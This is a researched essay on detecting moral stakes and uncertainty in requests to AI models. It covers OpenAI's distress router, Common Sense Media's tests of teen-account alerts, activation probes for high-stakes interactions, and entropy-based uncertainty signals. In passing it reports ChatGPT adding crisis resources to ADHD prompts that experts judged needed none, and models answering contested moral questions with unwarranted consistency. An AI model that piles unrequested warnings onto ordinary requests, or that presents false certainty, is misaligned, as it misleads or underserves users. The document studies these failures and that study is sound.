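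Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it continues to think, and then add to its answer, according to the OpenAI release notes. This could make some false alarms less harmful. In the emergency request, such a model could give the first-aid steps immediately and add detail if it thinks further.

### Tests with teenage accounts

Outsiders can't see most of the router's decisions, but they can test other features that depend on detecting distress. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk, such as suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, tested these protections with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and published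 the results that October.

For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

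Two accounts with much longer histories did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks. Child psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted crisis resources such as a hotline. The account produced two alerts, one of them three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, a second account produced two more alerts from 450 prompts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

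Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on the severity of a single one. OpenAI's explanation is that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The company told Marketplace that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Common Sense Media replies that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but it doesn't say how many.

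The two accounts that produced alerts had a long history and plenty of time to activate, so they fit either explanation. A better test would be to link a new account, leave it for a day and then make one explicit disclosure. An alert would count against the idea that the system needs a history.

Even a clear failure to send alerts wouldn't show that the router had failed. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports OpenAI's statement that its employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. A missing alert could therefore mean that the detector missed the conversation, that a reviewer decided against an alert or that the message never arrived. OpenAI might also reasonably set a higher threshold for alerting a parent than for changing models. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and an alert could have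 endangered a real child in that situation. The router may have switched models in all these conversations without the testers knowing.

The replies are a second kind of indirect evidence. Common Sense Media ran the same 390 mental-health prompts before and after the launch. For the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies that included any resource (a hotline, a named kind of professional or general medical help) fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Hotline referrals fell from 33% to 23%, while suggestions to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. After the launch, 77% of replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm still named a hotline, but for depression the share fell from 63% to 3%.

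ChatGPT also supplied a crisis resource for 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts judged that none of them called for one. Some of these may have been sensible suggestions to see a doctor, because the study defines a resource broadly. Still, the results suggest that ChatGPT handles explicit talk of suicide more reliably than other conditions. This agrees with what Common Sense Media (2025) had found a year earlier in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

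These figures don't show which model wrote each reply. If a reply lacked a hotline, the router could have failed to detect the distress, or a safety model could have detected it and given different advice. The two rounds of tests took place weeks apart, so changes to the underlying model may explain some of the differences. Common Sense Media didn't measure how far its raters agreed. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, so it has no obvious financial reason to be harsh on the company.

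Two of the tests point to difficulties that any separate trigger could face. In one, a tester playing a girl who had disclosed self-harm asked about knives as if for cooking. That message looks like an ordinary kitchen question on its own, so a trigger that evaluates each message also has to consider the earlier ones.

The other test concerned age. OpenAI says ChatGPT can estimate whether a user is under 18 and apply the teenage protections. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but the accounts never moved to the teenage version. OpenAI may want more than a user's word before restricting an adult account. Even so, the model that answers can have information that the system that switches accounts doesn't act on. A router could similarly leave a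 request with a fast model that detects the problem as soon as it starts to answer.

### Distress and moral stakes

Distress is one sign that a reply could matter a great deal, but OpenAI designed its categories (psychosis, suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot) to protect the user. Moral problems often involve danger to someone else, and the person asking may be calm.

In the feeding tube request, whether the router switches models could depend on how the daughter writes. It might detect her distress if she says that she hasn't slept and can't bear to decide, but probably not if she sets out her father's two documents as a lawyer would, even though the decision is the same. Switching to Instant also might not help her decide. OpenAI trained it to calm people and direct them to support, which she may well need, but she also needs help working out which document should count.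 An emotional message about the wedding speech could trigger the same switch with much less at stake.

The family asking for a message in the dead father's voice might mention their own grief, and a router could send the conversation to a model that is good at consoling them. That model might then write the widow a gentler and more convincing message. A distress detector would find nothing in the clerk's request for a formula, because the people who stand to lose their hardship payments aren't the ones typing.

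## Detecting moral stakes

A general stakes detector would have to estimate S, the harm a bad answer would do, for any request, and count harm to anyone the answer might affect, not only to a user in distress.

### What makes the stakes high

Moral stakes depend on how bad the possible harm is, how likely it is, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears it.

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a bad answer has a one-in-fifty chance of causing 500 units of harm and otherwise causes none, its expected harm is 10 units, the same as that of an answer certain to cause 10. A detector that responded only to the severity of an outcome would flag every mention of an air crash, even when a nervous passenger was asking whether to book an aisle seat.

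A harm that someone can notice and repair is less serious than a permanent one. If the landlord's clerk discovers the spreadsheet mistake after a week, the office can still pay the tenants what it owes them, but a tenant who has lost her home in the meantime may not get it back. One answer to a question can also be easier to reverse than another. If the daughter continues her father's tube feeding, she can still end it next week, while ending it will soon be final. That is a reason to take particular care before advising her to stop. But a week of treatment he didn't want would also be a harm that nobody could undo.

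The same loss hurts some people more than others. For example, a small monthly payment can matter a lot to a tenant in arrears. Consent also matters, because a climber who asks about a dangerous route can accept the danger for himself, but a clerk can't accept a loss on tenants' behalf.

In the cost rule, S measures what depends on the answer, which can be much less than what is at stake in the situation. If a woman whose mother has just died asks which font to use for the funeral programme, her situation is serious, but very little depends on the answer.

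The text of a request may also omit what determines the stakes. "Does 'within 14 days' include weekends?" could come from someone returning a pair of shoes or from someone appealing against deportation. A detector that reads only this message must give both the same score, which at best reflects the average stakes across everyone who might send it. If 99 out of 100 senders would lose 1 unit from a bad answer and the other would lose 1,000, the average is about 11 units, which is too high for the 99 and far too low for the person with the most to lose. Earlier messages or a question to the user might show which case it is.

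Reading a model's activations instead of the text doesn't solve this problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that activations follow entirely from the input, so they can't add information that the input lacks. An activation probe can only use, with little extra compute, what the model has already computed from the text.

### A probe for high-stakes interactions

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built the best-known detector of this kind in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They call an interaction high-stakes if the text indicates that a model's actions or outputs "could lead to substantial real-world consequences", as when a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. This is close to the sense of moral stakes used in the cost rule. But they had GPT-4o label their examples by whether the situation itself was high-stakes, so the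 message about the funeral programme might count.

GPT-4o also wrote the training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words, so they split the work into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations for a given topic, type of user and source of stakes. For example, when the topic was the environment, the users were teachers and students, and the source of stakes was permanent harm, it produced a class that discovers a chemical plant discharging untreated waste into the sea and a class that is losing interest in its composting project. It then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, in one of four languages and with varying length, tone and style.

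Finally, GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message and its own confidence, both from 1 to 10. The researchers removed messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, along with messages that contained the words most predictive of the stakes. About 8,000 messages remained. A classifier that used only word counts labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so the wording often revealed the stakes. Words such as "crisis" indicated high stakes, while "minor" and "delightful" indicated low stakes.

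The 17 sources of stakes in the prompts included permanent harm, mass impact and emotional vulnerability, which roughly match reversibility, size and who bears the harm. None was clearly about probability. Each message also received only one label, so the probe was never trained to distinguish a small loss for many people from a permanent loss for one.

The probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at layer 31 of 80. At that layer the model holds a list of 8,192 numbers, a, for each token. The simplest probe learns a weight for each of these numbers. Multiplying the numbers by their weights, θ (theta), and adding up the results gives the token a score, written θ·a. The mean probe averages this score over all n tokens:

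f = (θ·a₁ + θ·a₂ + … + θ·aₙ) / n

The function σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) then turns f into a number between 0 and 1.

The attention probe learns two sets of weights. One set, θᵥ, scores how high-stakes a token looks, and the other, θ_q, determines how much that token counts:

f = w₁(θᵥ·a₁) + w₂(θᵥ·a₂) + … + wₙ(θᵥ·aₙ)

wᵢ = e^(θ_q·aᵢ) / (e^(θ_q·a₁) + … + e^(θ_q·aₙ))

Suppose a message has four tokens that score −1, −1, −1 and 5. The mean probe gets f = 0.5 and a final score of 0.62. If the attention probe gives the last token a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, f is 3.2 and the final score is 0.96. But if it gives the last token 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, the high-scoring token has little effect, f is −0.4 and the final score is 0.40. In a real example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" scored high, but "research" and "purposes" received most of the weight, and the probe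 classified the message as low-stakes.

### How well the probe works

The researchers tested the probes on six datasets that differ considerably from the synthetic training messages. GPT-4o labelled these too, and two people rated each of 20 examples per dataset to check its labels.

| Dataset | Contents | Test examples | Reviewers agreed with GPT-4o | Reviewers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
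| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 89% | 80% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 87% | 79% |
| MT Samples | Doctors' medical reports | 604 | 93% | 85% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 84% | 78% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 92% | 85% |
| Aya Redteaming | Multilingual prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 75% | 58% |

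The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. Probes that used the whole text, such as the mean and attention probes, did better than one that used only the last token, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with language models that classified the same conversations as high-stakes or not. They prompted some of these models and fine-tuned others (trained them further) on the synthetic examples. The probes beat the models with one billion parameters and performed about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion. Two larger prompted models, Gemma-27B and Llama-70B, did best overall.

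The probe's great advantage is that it needs little computation. The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This comparison assumes that Llama-70B is already processing the conversation to answer it. A service could therefore apply the probe after its usual model reads a request, then decide whether the model should reason before replying. A router that acts before any model has read the request would need more computation to use the probe.

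The probe improves with a few labelled examples from the setting where it will operate. In their summary of the study, McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted Llama-70B. They didn't give the language-model classifiers these examples, which might have improved them too.

The probes did worse than nearly all the language models on the Mental Health posts, and the researchers don't know why. Of the six datasets, this one is most similar to the distressed conversations that OpenAI wanted its router to detect.

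### When high-stakes messages are rare

At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected about 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model classifier, the prompted Llama-70B, detected about 55%.

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 messages are high-stakes. The probe catches 43 of them. It also raises 99 false alarms, 1% of the other 9,900, so about 30% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 messages are high-stakes, it catches about four and raises 100 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms are correct. The prompted Llama-70B would do little better, with about 5%. In the test sets, where half of the examples were high-stakes, 98% of the probe's alarms would have been correct at the same threshold.

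McKenzie and colleagues accept that their probe couldn't work alone if each alarm directly affected a user. But they argue that when an alarm only triggers further analysis, a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be reasonable, because the probe catches far more high-stakes cases at those rates.

The reply is mostly convincing for reasoning effort. Suppose that the probe catches 90 of the 100 high-stakes messages at a false positive rate of 20% (the 90 is invented). It then flags 2,070 messages, and giving each one $1 of extra reasoning costs $2,070, compared with $142 at the stricter threshold. The difference works out to about $41 for each of the 47 additional high-stakes messages caught. Even if longer thought improves the answer to only one in 50 of them, each improvement costs about $2,050, which is good value when a bad answer could lead to someone losing their home.

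However, one in five ordinary messages would also get a slower reply, and the delays add up over a conversation. According to Gao, if each harmless message sets off an alarm with probability p, and the alarms are independent, a harmless conversation of n messages sets off at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 messages, this is 18% when p is 1% and 99% when p is 20%. Alarms within one conversation are probably not independent, so the real figures should be lower. The cumulative probability hardly matters if an alarm only adds reasoning to a single reply. But if an alarm moves the rest of the conversation to a slower model, a loose threshold would send nearly every long conversation there.

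### Two stages

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with the slower classifiers. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model then scores the ones where the probe's score is least certain. The system averages the two scores for these conversations and keeps the probe's score for the rest. The researchers measured uncertainty by closeness to the median score rather than to 0.5, because the probe's scores weren't reliable enough as probabilities.

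In this arrangement, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters checked only 40% of the cases and did as well as when it checked all of them alone. Adding a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters also improved the result, even though that model was worse than the probe, so the two probably made different mistakes. But adding a prompted model of the same size made the result much worse, and no combination beat the prompted Llama-70B.

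Choosing cases near the median works in a test set that is half high-stakes, because the median lies between the two groups. In real traffic with 1% high-stakes messages, the median message is ordinary. If the probe ranked messages perfectly, the high-stakes ones would all be in the top 1%, and a second stage that checked the middle 40% would miss them. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this selection for actual use, where the system would instead pass on conversations flagged as high-stakes. For routing, the answering model could be the second stage, prompted to think first about what could go wrong and for whom.

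Probes are also attractive for other kinds of monitoring because they need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this efficiency as central to proposals for detecting misuse with probes, since no second model has to read the whole text.

### The missing borderline cases

The main weakness of these results as evidence about moral questions is that the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the test sets as well as the training data. They discarded every example that GPT-4o scored 4 to 7 for stakes or was unsure about, then balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. (The main text gives the confidence cut-off for the test sets as 8, but an appendix gives it as 6.) The AUROC of 0.91 therefore measures how well the probe separates examples scored 8 to 10 from those scored 1 to 3.

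This is a sensible way to test whether a model represents stakes at all, but many requests for moral advice probably fall in the gap. A question about whether to report a colleague's small expenses fraud, or whether to move an ageing parent into a home, could easily be rated 5 or 6. Among the training messages the researchers show as too ambiguous to keep is an argument for disclosing an error even if it means losing a hoped-for achievement, which is one of the most clearly moral of their published examples.

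Borderline cases could lower the AUROC considerably. Suppose half of the messages that deserve longer thought are borderline, and so are half of those that don't. Then only a quarter of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC contain two clear cases. If the probe correctly ranks 95% of these pairs, 80% of the pairs with one borderline case and 60% of the pairs with two, its AUROC is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 0.79. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

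Even on the remaining cases, two reviewers gave the same high- or low-stakes label only 78% of the time overall, and 58% of the time on Aya Redteaming, where cultural knowledge often mattered. They agreed with GPT-4o in 87% of cases. McKenzie and colleagues take this as support for GPT-4o's labels, but they acknowledge that the probe may have learned the concept of high stakes reflected in those labels rather than a more general one. For borderline cases, a developer may need to collect several human ratings for each message and record the disagreement instead of a single label.

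### What misleads the probe

The researchers wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for failures. In one, someone had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and wondered whether that was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but as low-stakes without the word "emergency". It could also miss a serious request that used ethical language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering". It could miss one that followed a harmless request too, as when a user asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a serious message, and a phrase such as "minor wound" could do the same.

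These examples show how the probe can fail but not how often. They matter for moral requests because people tend to describe their own questionable plans in mild terms. Across the test sets, the probe also rated the stakes lower than GPT-4o did. A developer could correct for a general underestimate by lowering the threshold, but a message that the probe had misread would still be ranked wrongly.

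### Later tests

Gao retested the approach on the medical reports using a more practical measure, the number of high-stakes cases a detector catches at a threshold fixed in advance. He chose each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false positive rate would stay below 5%.

| Detector | AUROC | High-stakes cases caught | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% |
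| Activation probe | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% |
| Both combined | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% |

The AUROCs are almost the same, but the combined detector catches far more cases than the one that uses only words. All three detectors could also have caught more, because their actual false positive rates were well below the 5% allowed. The thresholds had to be conservative because they were set using only 69 low-stakes examples. If a threshold's true false positive rate were 5%, the chance that none of 59 low-stakes examples would exceed it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A developer therefore needs at least 59 low-stakes examples to guarantee a 5% limit with 95% confidence, and 299 to guarantee a 1% limit. MTS Dialog contains only 43 low-stakes test examples, so a result at a 1% false positive rate means little for that dataset.

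Gao's words-only detector also did surprisingly well, given that McKenzie and colleagues had found their probe far better than word statistics. But they trained their word-based classifier on synthetic messages. Gao's may have done better because it was trained on medical reports, where a small set of words could reveal a lot about the stakes.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained high-stakes probes on another model, Gemma-3-27B, and tested them on four of the six datasets. About 80 synthetic examples were enough to come within a few hundredths of the best AUROC, and what a probe learned from one kind of conversation mostly carried over to the others. A developer could therefore build a stakes detector for a particular service with few examples. On ToolACE, however, the AUROC stayed at about 0.82 even with 590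 examples, compared with 0.96 or more on the other three datasets. This gap is worrying because AI agents with access to tools can do harm directly. The study reused the labels from the original datasets, again without scores of 4 to 7, so it doesn't show how probes handle borderline cases.

Checkervarty also trained probes to recognise replies that could harm someone. In a test on everyday dilemmas, each prompt came with one harmful and one harmless reply. A probe that recognised only the topic would have scored 0.5, and the probes averaged 0.97. These probes are closer to measuring S, because their scores depend on what the reply would do. A service could use them to send a harmful draft back for more thought. They would still need training on disputed cases, because the study kept only pairs that its language-model judges labelled consistently.

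### Moral content or the word "morally"?

A developer might try to detect moral content instead of stakes by looking for the parts of a model that respond to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) shows how such a search can go wrong, based on a study of 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

They began with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave each model two versions of a phrase, such as stealing or buying something, copied one head's output from one version into the other, and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each model they picked ten heads that had a large effect on moral verdicts. Earlier studies had often called components moral on similar evidence.

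Liga and colleagues then added a matched control. In some of their new pairs, the two actions differed morally, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. In others, they differed by another standard, such as greeting and avoiding the host of a party, or inspecting and forgetting a tent before a camping trip. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 on which the raters largely agreed.

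The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about manners, prudence, taste or evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing the heads also weakened the models' other verdicts at least as much as their moral ones, so the heads seem to help with evaluation in general.

The researchers also examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate tool extracts from a model's activations. The features that had seemed moral responded mainly to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a meaningless phrase containing the word ("The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally") as for a moral one, and barely active for a moral phrase without it. A detector built on these features would flag a student's question about what "morally" means and miss all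 five test requests, since none of them needs to contain the word.

This doesn't rule out a detector for moral content. When the models completed a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard that raters had chosen, such as morality or manners, in 81% to 92% of cases. A classifier could also read this information from the models' activations. When tested on pairs that differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own, it picked out the one about another person 90% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about who is harmed, which a stakes detector needs.

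A developer who wants to use this information should train a probe on moral phrases and closely matched non-moral ones, without words that give away which is which. Even then, the probe would detect moral content, which is different from moral stakes. Mocking a child is a moral matter, but usually a less serious one than forgetting to check a climbing rope. The phrases in the study also state plainly what someone does, which real requests often don't.

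### Three of the test requests

Nobody has run the probe of McKenzie and colleagues on the test requests, but its training suggests what it would do.

The detector would almost certainly give the emergency request a high score, since the need for an immediate emergency response was one source of stakes in its training prompts. The score would be right, but longer reasoning would only delay the reply, so a stakes detector also needs a rule that sends urgent requests with a standard answer straight to the fast model.

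The feeding tube request should also score high, even if the daughter writes calmly, because the probe did well on medical reports, which are usually unemotional. More reasoning is appropriate for this request. But if she next asks what to write in her father's birthday card, the earlier messages could keep the score high even though the stakes are low.

The probe would probably give the spreadsheet request a low score because the message doesn't mention hardship payments, although the words "tenant" and "behind with the rent" might raise the score a little. At a false positive rate of 30%, the threshold could be low enough for the request to trigger more reasoning, but almost a third of ordinary spreadsheet questions would trigger it too. The model could then ask what the column contains, and the clerk's reply would give the detector the missing information.

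## Uncertainty as a signal of moral difficulty

A stakes detector can't show how likely the model's quick answer is to be bad. The usual way to estimate this is to use the model's own uncertainty, which works fairly well in mathematics. But a model can be unsure about a moral question for several reasons, and thinking longer doesn't help with all of them.

### What a model can be unsure about

The feeding tube request could leave a model unsure of the facts. Thinking can help it recall or work out some of them, such as how hospitals usually treat conflicting documents. But the model can't work out whether the father understood the later document when he signed it, so it should ask the daughter.

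A model can also be unsure what the user means. Someone who asks whether to "say something" about a friend's wedding speech might mean talking to the friend privately beforehand or commenting to the other guests. Thinking briefly about the context may settle this. If it doesn't, the model can ask which one the user means or answer both versions.

Moral uncertainty can remain even when the facts and the request are clear. Longer reasoning can help most here, because the model may have overlooked someone's interests or treated two similar cases differently. The considerations may still be balanced afterward, in which case an honest reply would explain the conflict.

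Separately, a model might have good grounds for predicting that people would split evenly in judging the wedding speech. More thought could improve that prediction but couldn't resolve the disagreement, so the reply should mention it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that some uncertainty about norms is worth keeping and communicating, although models convey it poorly.

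Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation that more knowledge wouldn't remove. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska treat disagreement among people who label moral texts as aleatoric, and model it instead of taking the majority label as the truth. Moral uncertainty doesn't clearly fit either category, because philosophers dispute whether moral questions always have a right answer.

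Some proposals ignore differences in why a model is uncertain. In *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Atf and Lewis (2025) sort uncertainty into three levels. When uncertainty is low, the system answers with a disclaimer. When it is medium, the system gives a partial answer and a reference, and when it is high, the system warns the user and refers them to an expert. These rules are easy to audit, but a vague question about a wedding speech and a real conflict about a feeding tube could both reach the high level, even though the wedding speech request needs only a short question to the user.

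### How to measure uncertainty

Several of the common signals use entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of options:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

When one option is certain, H is 0 bits. When two options are equally likely, it is 1 bit.

Token entropy applies this formula to the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and began each reply with the word "Case", so that the next token would almost always be "1" or "2". A model gives every possible token a score, and the probability of the first option is

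p₁ = e^(l₁) / (e^(l₁) + e^(l₂))

where l₁ and l₂ are the scores of the two tokens. Scores of 2 and 0 give p₁ = 0.88 and an entropy of 0.53 bits. In an ordinary reply, token entropy is harder to interpret, because a model may be torn between the words "speech" and "toast" without being torn about the advice.

Self-consistency, the agreement among repeated answers that some methods use to set budgets, avoids this problem when the answers are short.

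Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. A program samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Without the grouping, ten differently worded replies would score log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if they all gave the same advice.

The result depends on how the program groups the replies, and grouping them by recommendation ignores differences in their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) compared people's and models' judgments of 500 moral cases and found that models often matched the majority verdict but gave different weight than people did to grounds such as harm, respect and promises. Ten replies from one model could also weigh these grounds differently and still form a single group because they make the same recommendation.

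The simplest signal of uncertainty is the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an exploratory study of one small model, Llama rated its confidence at 8 on a trolley problem even though its reply said there was no one right answer. The rating may have reflected confidence in its explanation, or it may have meant very little.

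A service can also give several models the same question and count how many pairs agree. Agreement between models is the only one of these signals that doesn't depend on a single model's assessment of its own answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a program samples ten replies to each of two test requests. For the wedding speech, six replies advise telling the friend and four advise saying nothing. For the feeding tube, all ten advise following the father's most recent document.

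Wedding speech: H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits

Feeding tube: H = −(1 × log₂ 1) = 0 bits

With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the model reasons longer about the wedding speech and answers the feeding tube question quickly, although a bad answer about the feeding tube would do a hundred times as much harm in the earlier example. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag a score of 0 flags every request. Weighting the scores by the stakes doesn't help either, since the wedding speech still scores 1 × 0.971 = 0.971 and the feeding tube 100 × 0 = 0.

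Ten matching replies are also weaker evidence than they look. If the model gave different advice a quarter of the time, about 6% of ten-reply samples would still match throughout (0.75¹⁰). A larger sample would reveal occasional different answers, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

### From uncertain models to decisive ones

The method of comparing clear and ambiguous cases goes back to Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario had two actions to choose from. They wrote six versions of each scenario, using three question styles and both orders of the actions, and sampled ten answers to each version of the ambiguous scenarios.

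Most models chose the obvious action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, so their uncertainty could be used to trigger longer thinking. But seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, also had clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, favoring one action over the other by about 80 to 20 on average. Scherrer and colleagues suggested that safety procedures such as training on human preferences had taught these models to favor certain actions, and that this carried over to the ambiguous scenarios.

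Two features of the study limit what it shows about difficulty. The researchers wrote 100 of the ambiguous scenarios themselves and had a model generate the rest, without checking whether people disagreed about them. They also recorded an even split whenever a model gave no valid answer to a version of a question, so some of the apparent uncertainty may have been a failure to answer.

Later models are more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 of the same ambiguous scenarios, with 60 answers per scenario. In 19 models, the median probability of choosing the action that broke a moral rule was below one half, and newer releases from most companies tended to fall below one quarter. Turning reasoning on made only a marginal difference. A trigger that relied on models being unsure about ambiguous questions would therefore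 have worked better on many 2023 models than on their successors.

Kwon and colleagues found that confidence depended more on the model than on the moral question. Across 32 open models and nine types of choice, most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything and Llama models were less so. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are much less sure whether a car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident about both. A threshold set for one model could therefore fail on another. These results are averages for each type of choice, though, so entropy might still help identify hard cases within a type.

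*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models on 14 choices between two patients. People went against the majority in 17% of their choices, and the models in 0.2% to 6% of theirs. This comparison needs care because the human figure comes from many people, while each model's figure comes from asking one model 60 times. A single person asked repeatedly might also give the same answer every time. A more telling difference is that the models rarely chose an option such as flipping a coin when the researchers offered one, whereas people often express indecision in such cases.

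In the later kidney study by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, models overwhelmingly preferred to choose at random. The models and the questions both differed, so either could explain the change. The contrast also shows a limitation of entropy as a measure, since a model that recommends a coin flip ten times out of ten has an entropy of 0 even though it is effectively calling the case a tie.

Models are similarly decisive about everyday dilemmas. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For 200 of the posts, it sampled 15 verdicts per model, with five possible verdicts, and measured their entropy on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1. The average was 0.04 for GPT-4.1, 0.06 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.16 for DeepSeek V3. Since even a 14-to-1 split scores about 0.15,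 GPT-4.1 must have given the same verdict all 15 times on at least 70% of the posts.

The remaining variation still predicted which verdicts would change when the researchers altered the post. The correlation ranged from 0.49 in DeepSeek V3, the least consistent model, to 0.23 in GPT-4.1, the most consistent. As a model becomes more consistent, its entropy varies less and so is less useful for telling fragile verdicts from stable ones.

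### Predicting where people disagree

If a model's own hesitation is a poor guide, a trigger could instead estimate how much people would disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how well models reproduce such disagreement, using 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum and 51,776 judgments by its users. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's answers that did. If 20 of 40 people found it acceptable and a model did so in 36 of 40 attempts, the gap would be 0.4.

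Models matched people well where people agreed. The average gap between GPT models and people was 0.25 across all dilemmas but about 0.34 where people were almost evenly divided. If people split 50 to 50, a model with a gap of 0.34 splits 84 to 16. The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Ten values accounted for 82% of those in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common values accounted for 35% of theirs.

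These figures measure how closely a model's repeated verdicts match a crowd's. They don't show how well the model would estimate the crowd's split if asked directly, which is closer to what a trigger needs. The crowd was also unusual because it consisted of people who chose to comment on a forum. After the posts were rewritten, the researchers kept only the 7% that a model didn't recognise as coming from that forum.

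Data on human judgments can improve the match. Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values that people tend to raise on each topic, and reported a 64% improvement in alignment. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) studied a different task, labelling the moral values expressed in a text. They trained a small language model on the whole spread of human labels instead of a single correct label, and its uncertainty then followed human disagreement more closely.

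A small model trained this way on requests for advice could run before the main model answers. It might flag the feeding tube request even if the main model gave the same advice every time, because it would predict disagreement among people. It would also flag the wedding speech, so it would still need an estimate of the stakes. The spreadsheet request would probably get a low score, since most readers would see an ordinary formula.

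### Confident and wrong

The worked example points to a general objection to using a model's uncertainty as a trigger.

1. Training can make a model give the same answer to a contested question every time.
2. Such a model is as consistent on hard questions as on easy ones, so its consistency is no evidence that a question is easy.
3. A trigger should let a serious case through without further thought only if it has evidence that the quick answer is good.
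4. Low uncertainty therefore cannot clear a serious case.

The first premise is well supported on consistency. The cause of that consistency is less certain, because the models that Scherrer and colleagues found decisive were also mostly large, and comparing finished models can't separate the effect of preference training from that of size. The objection doesn't depend on the cause, however. It requires only that some models be consistent on contested questions, and later studies have found many that are.

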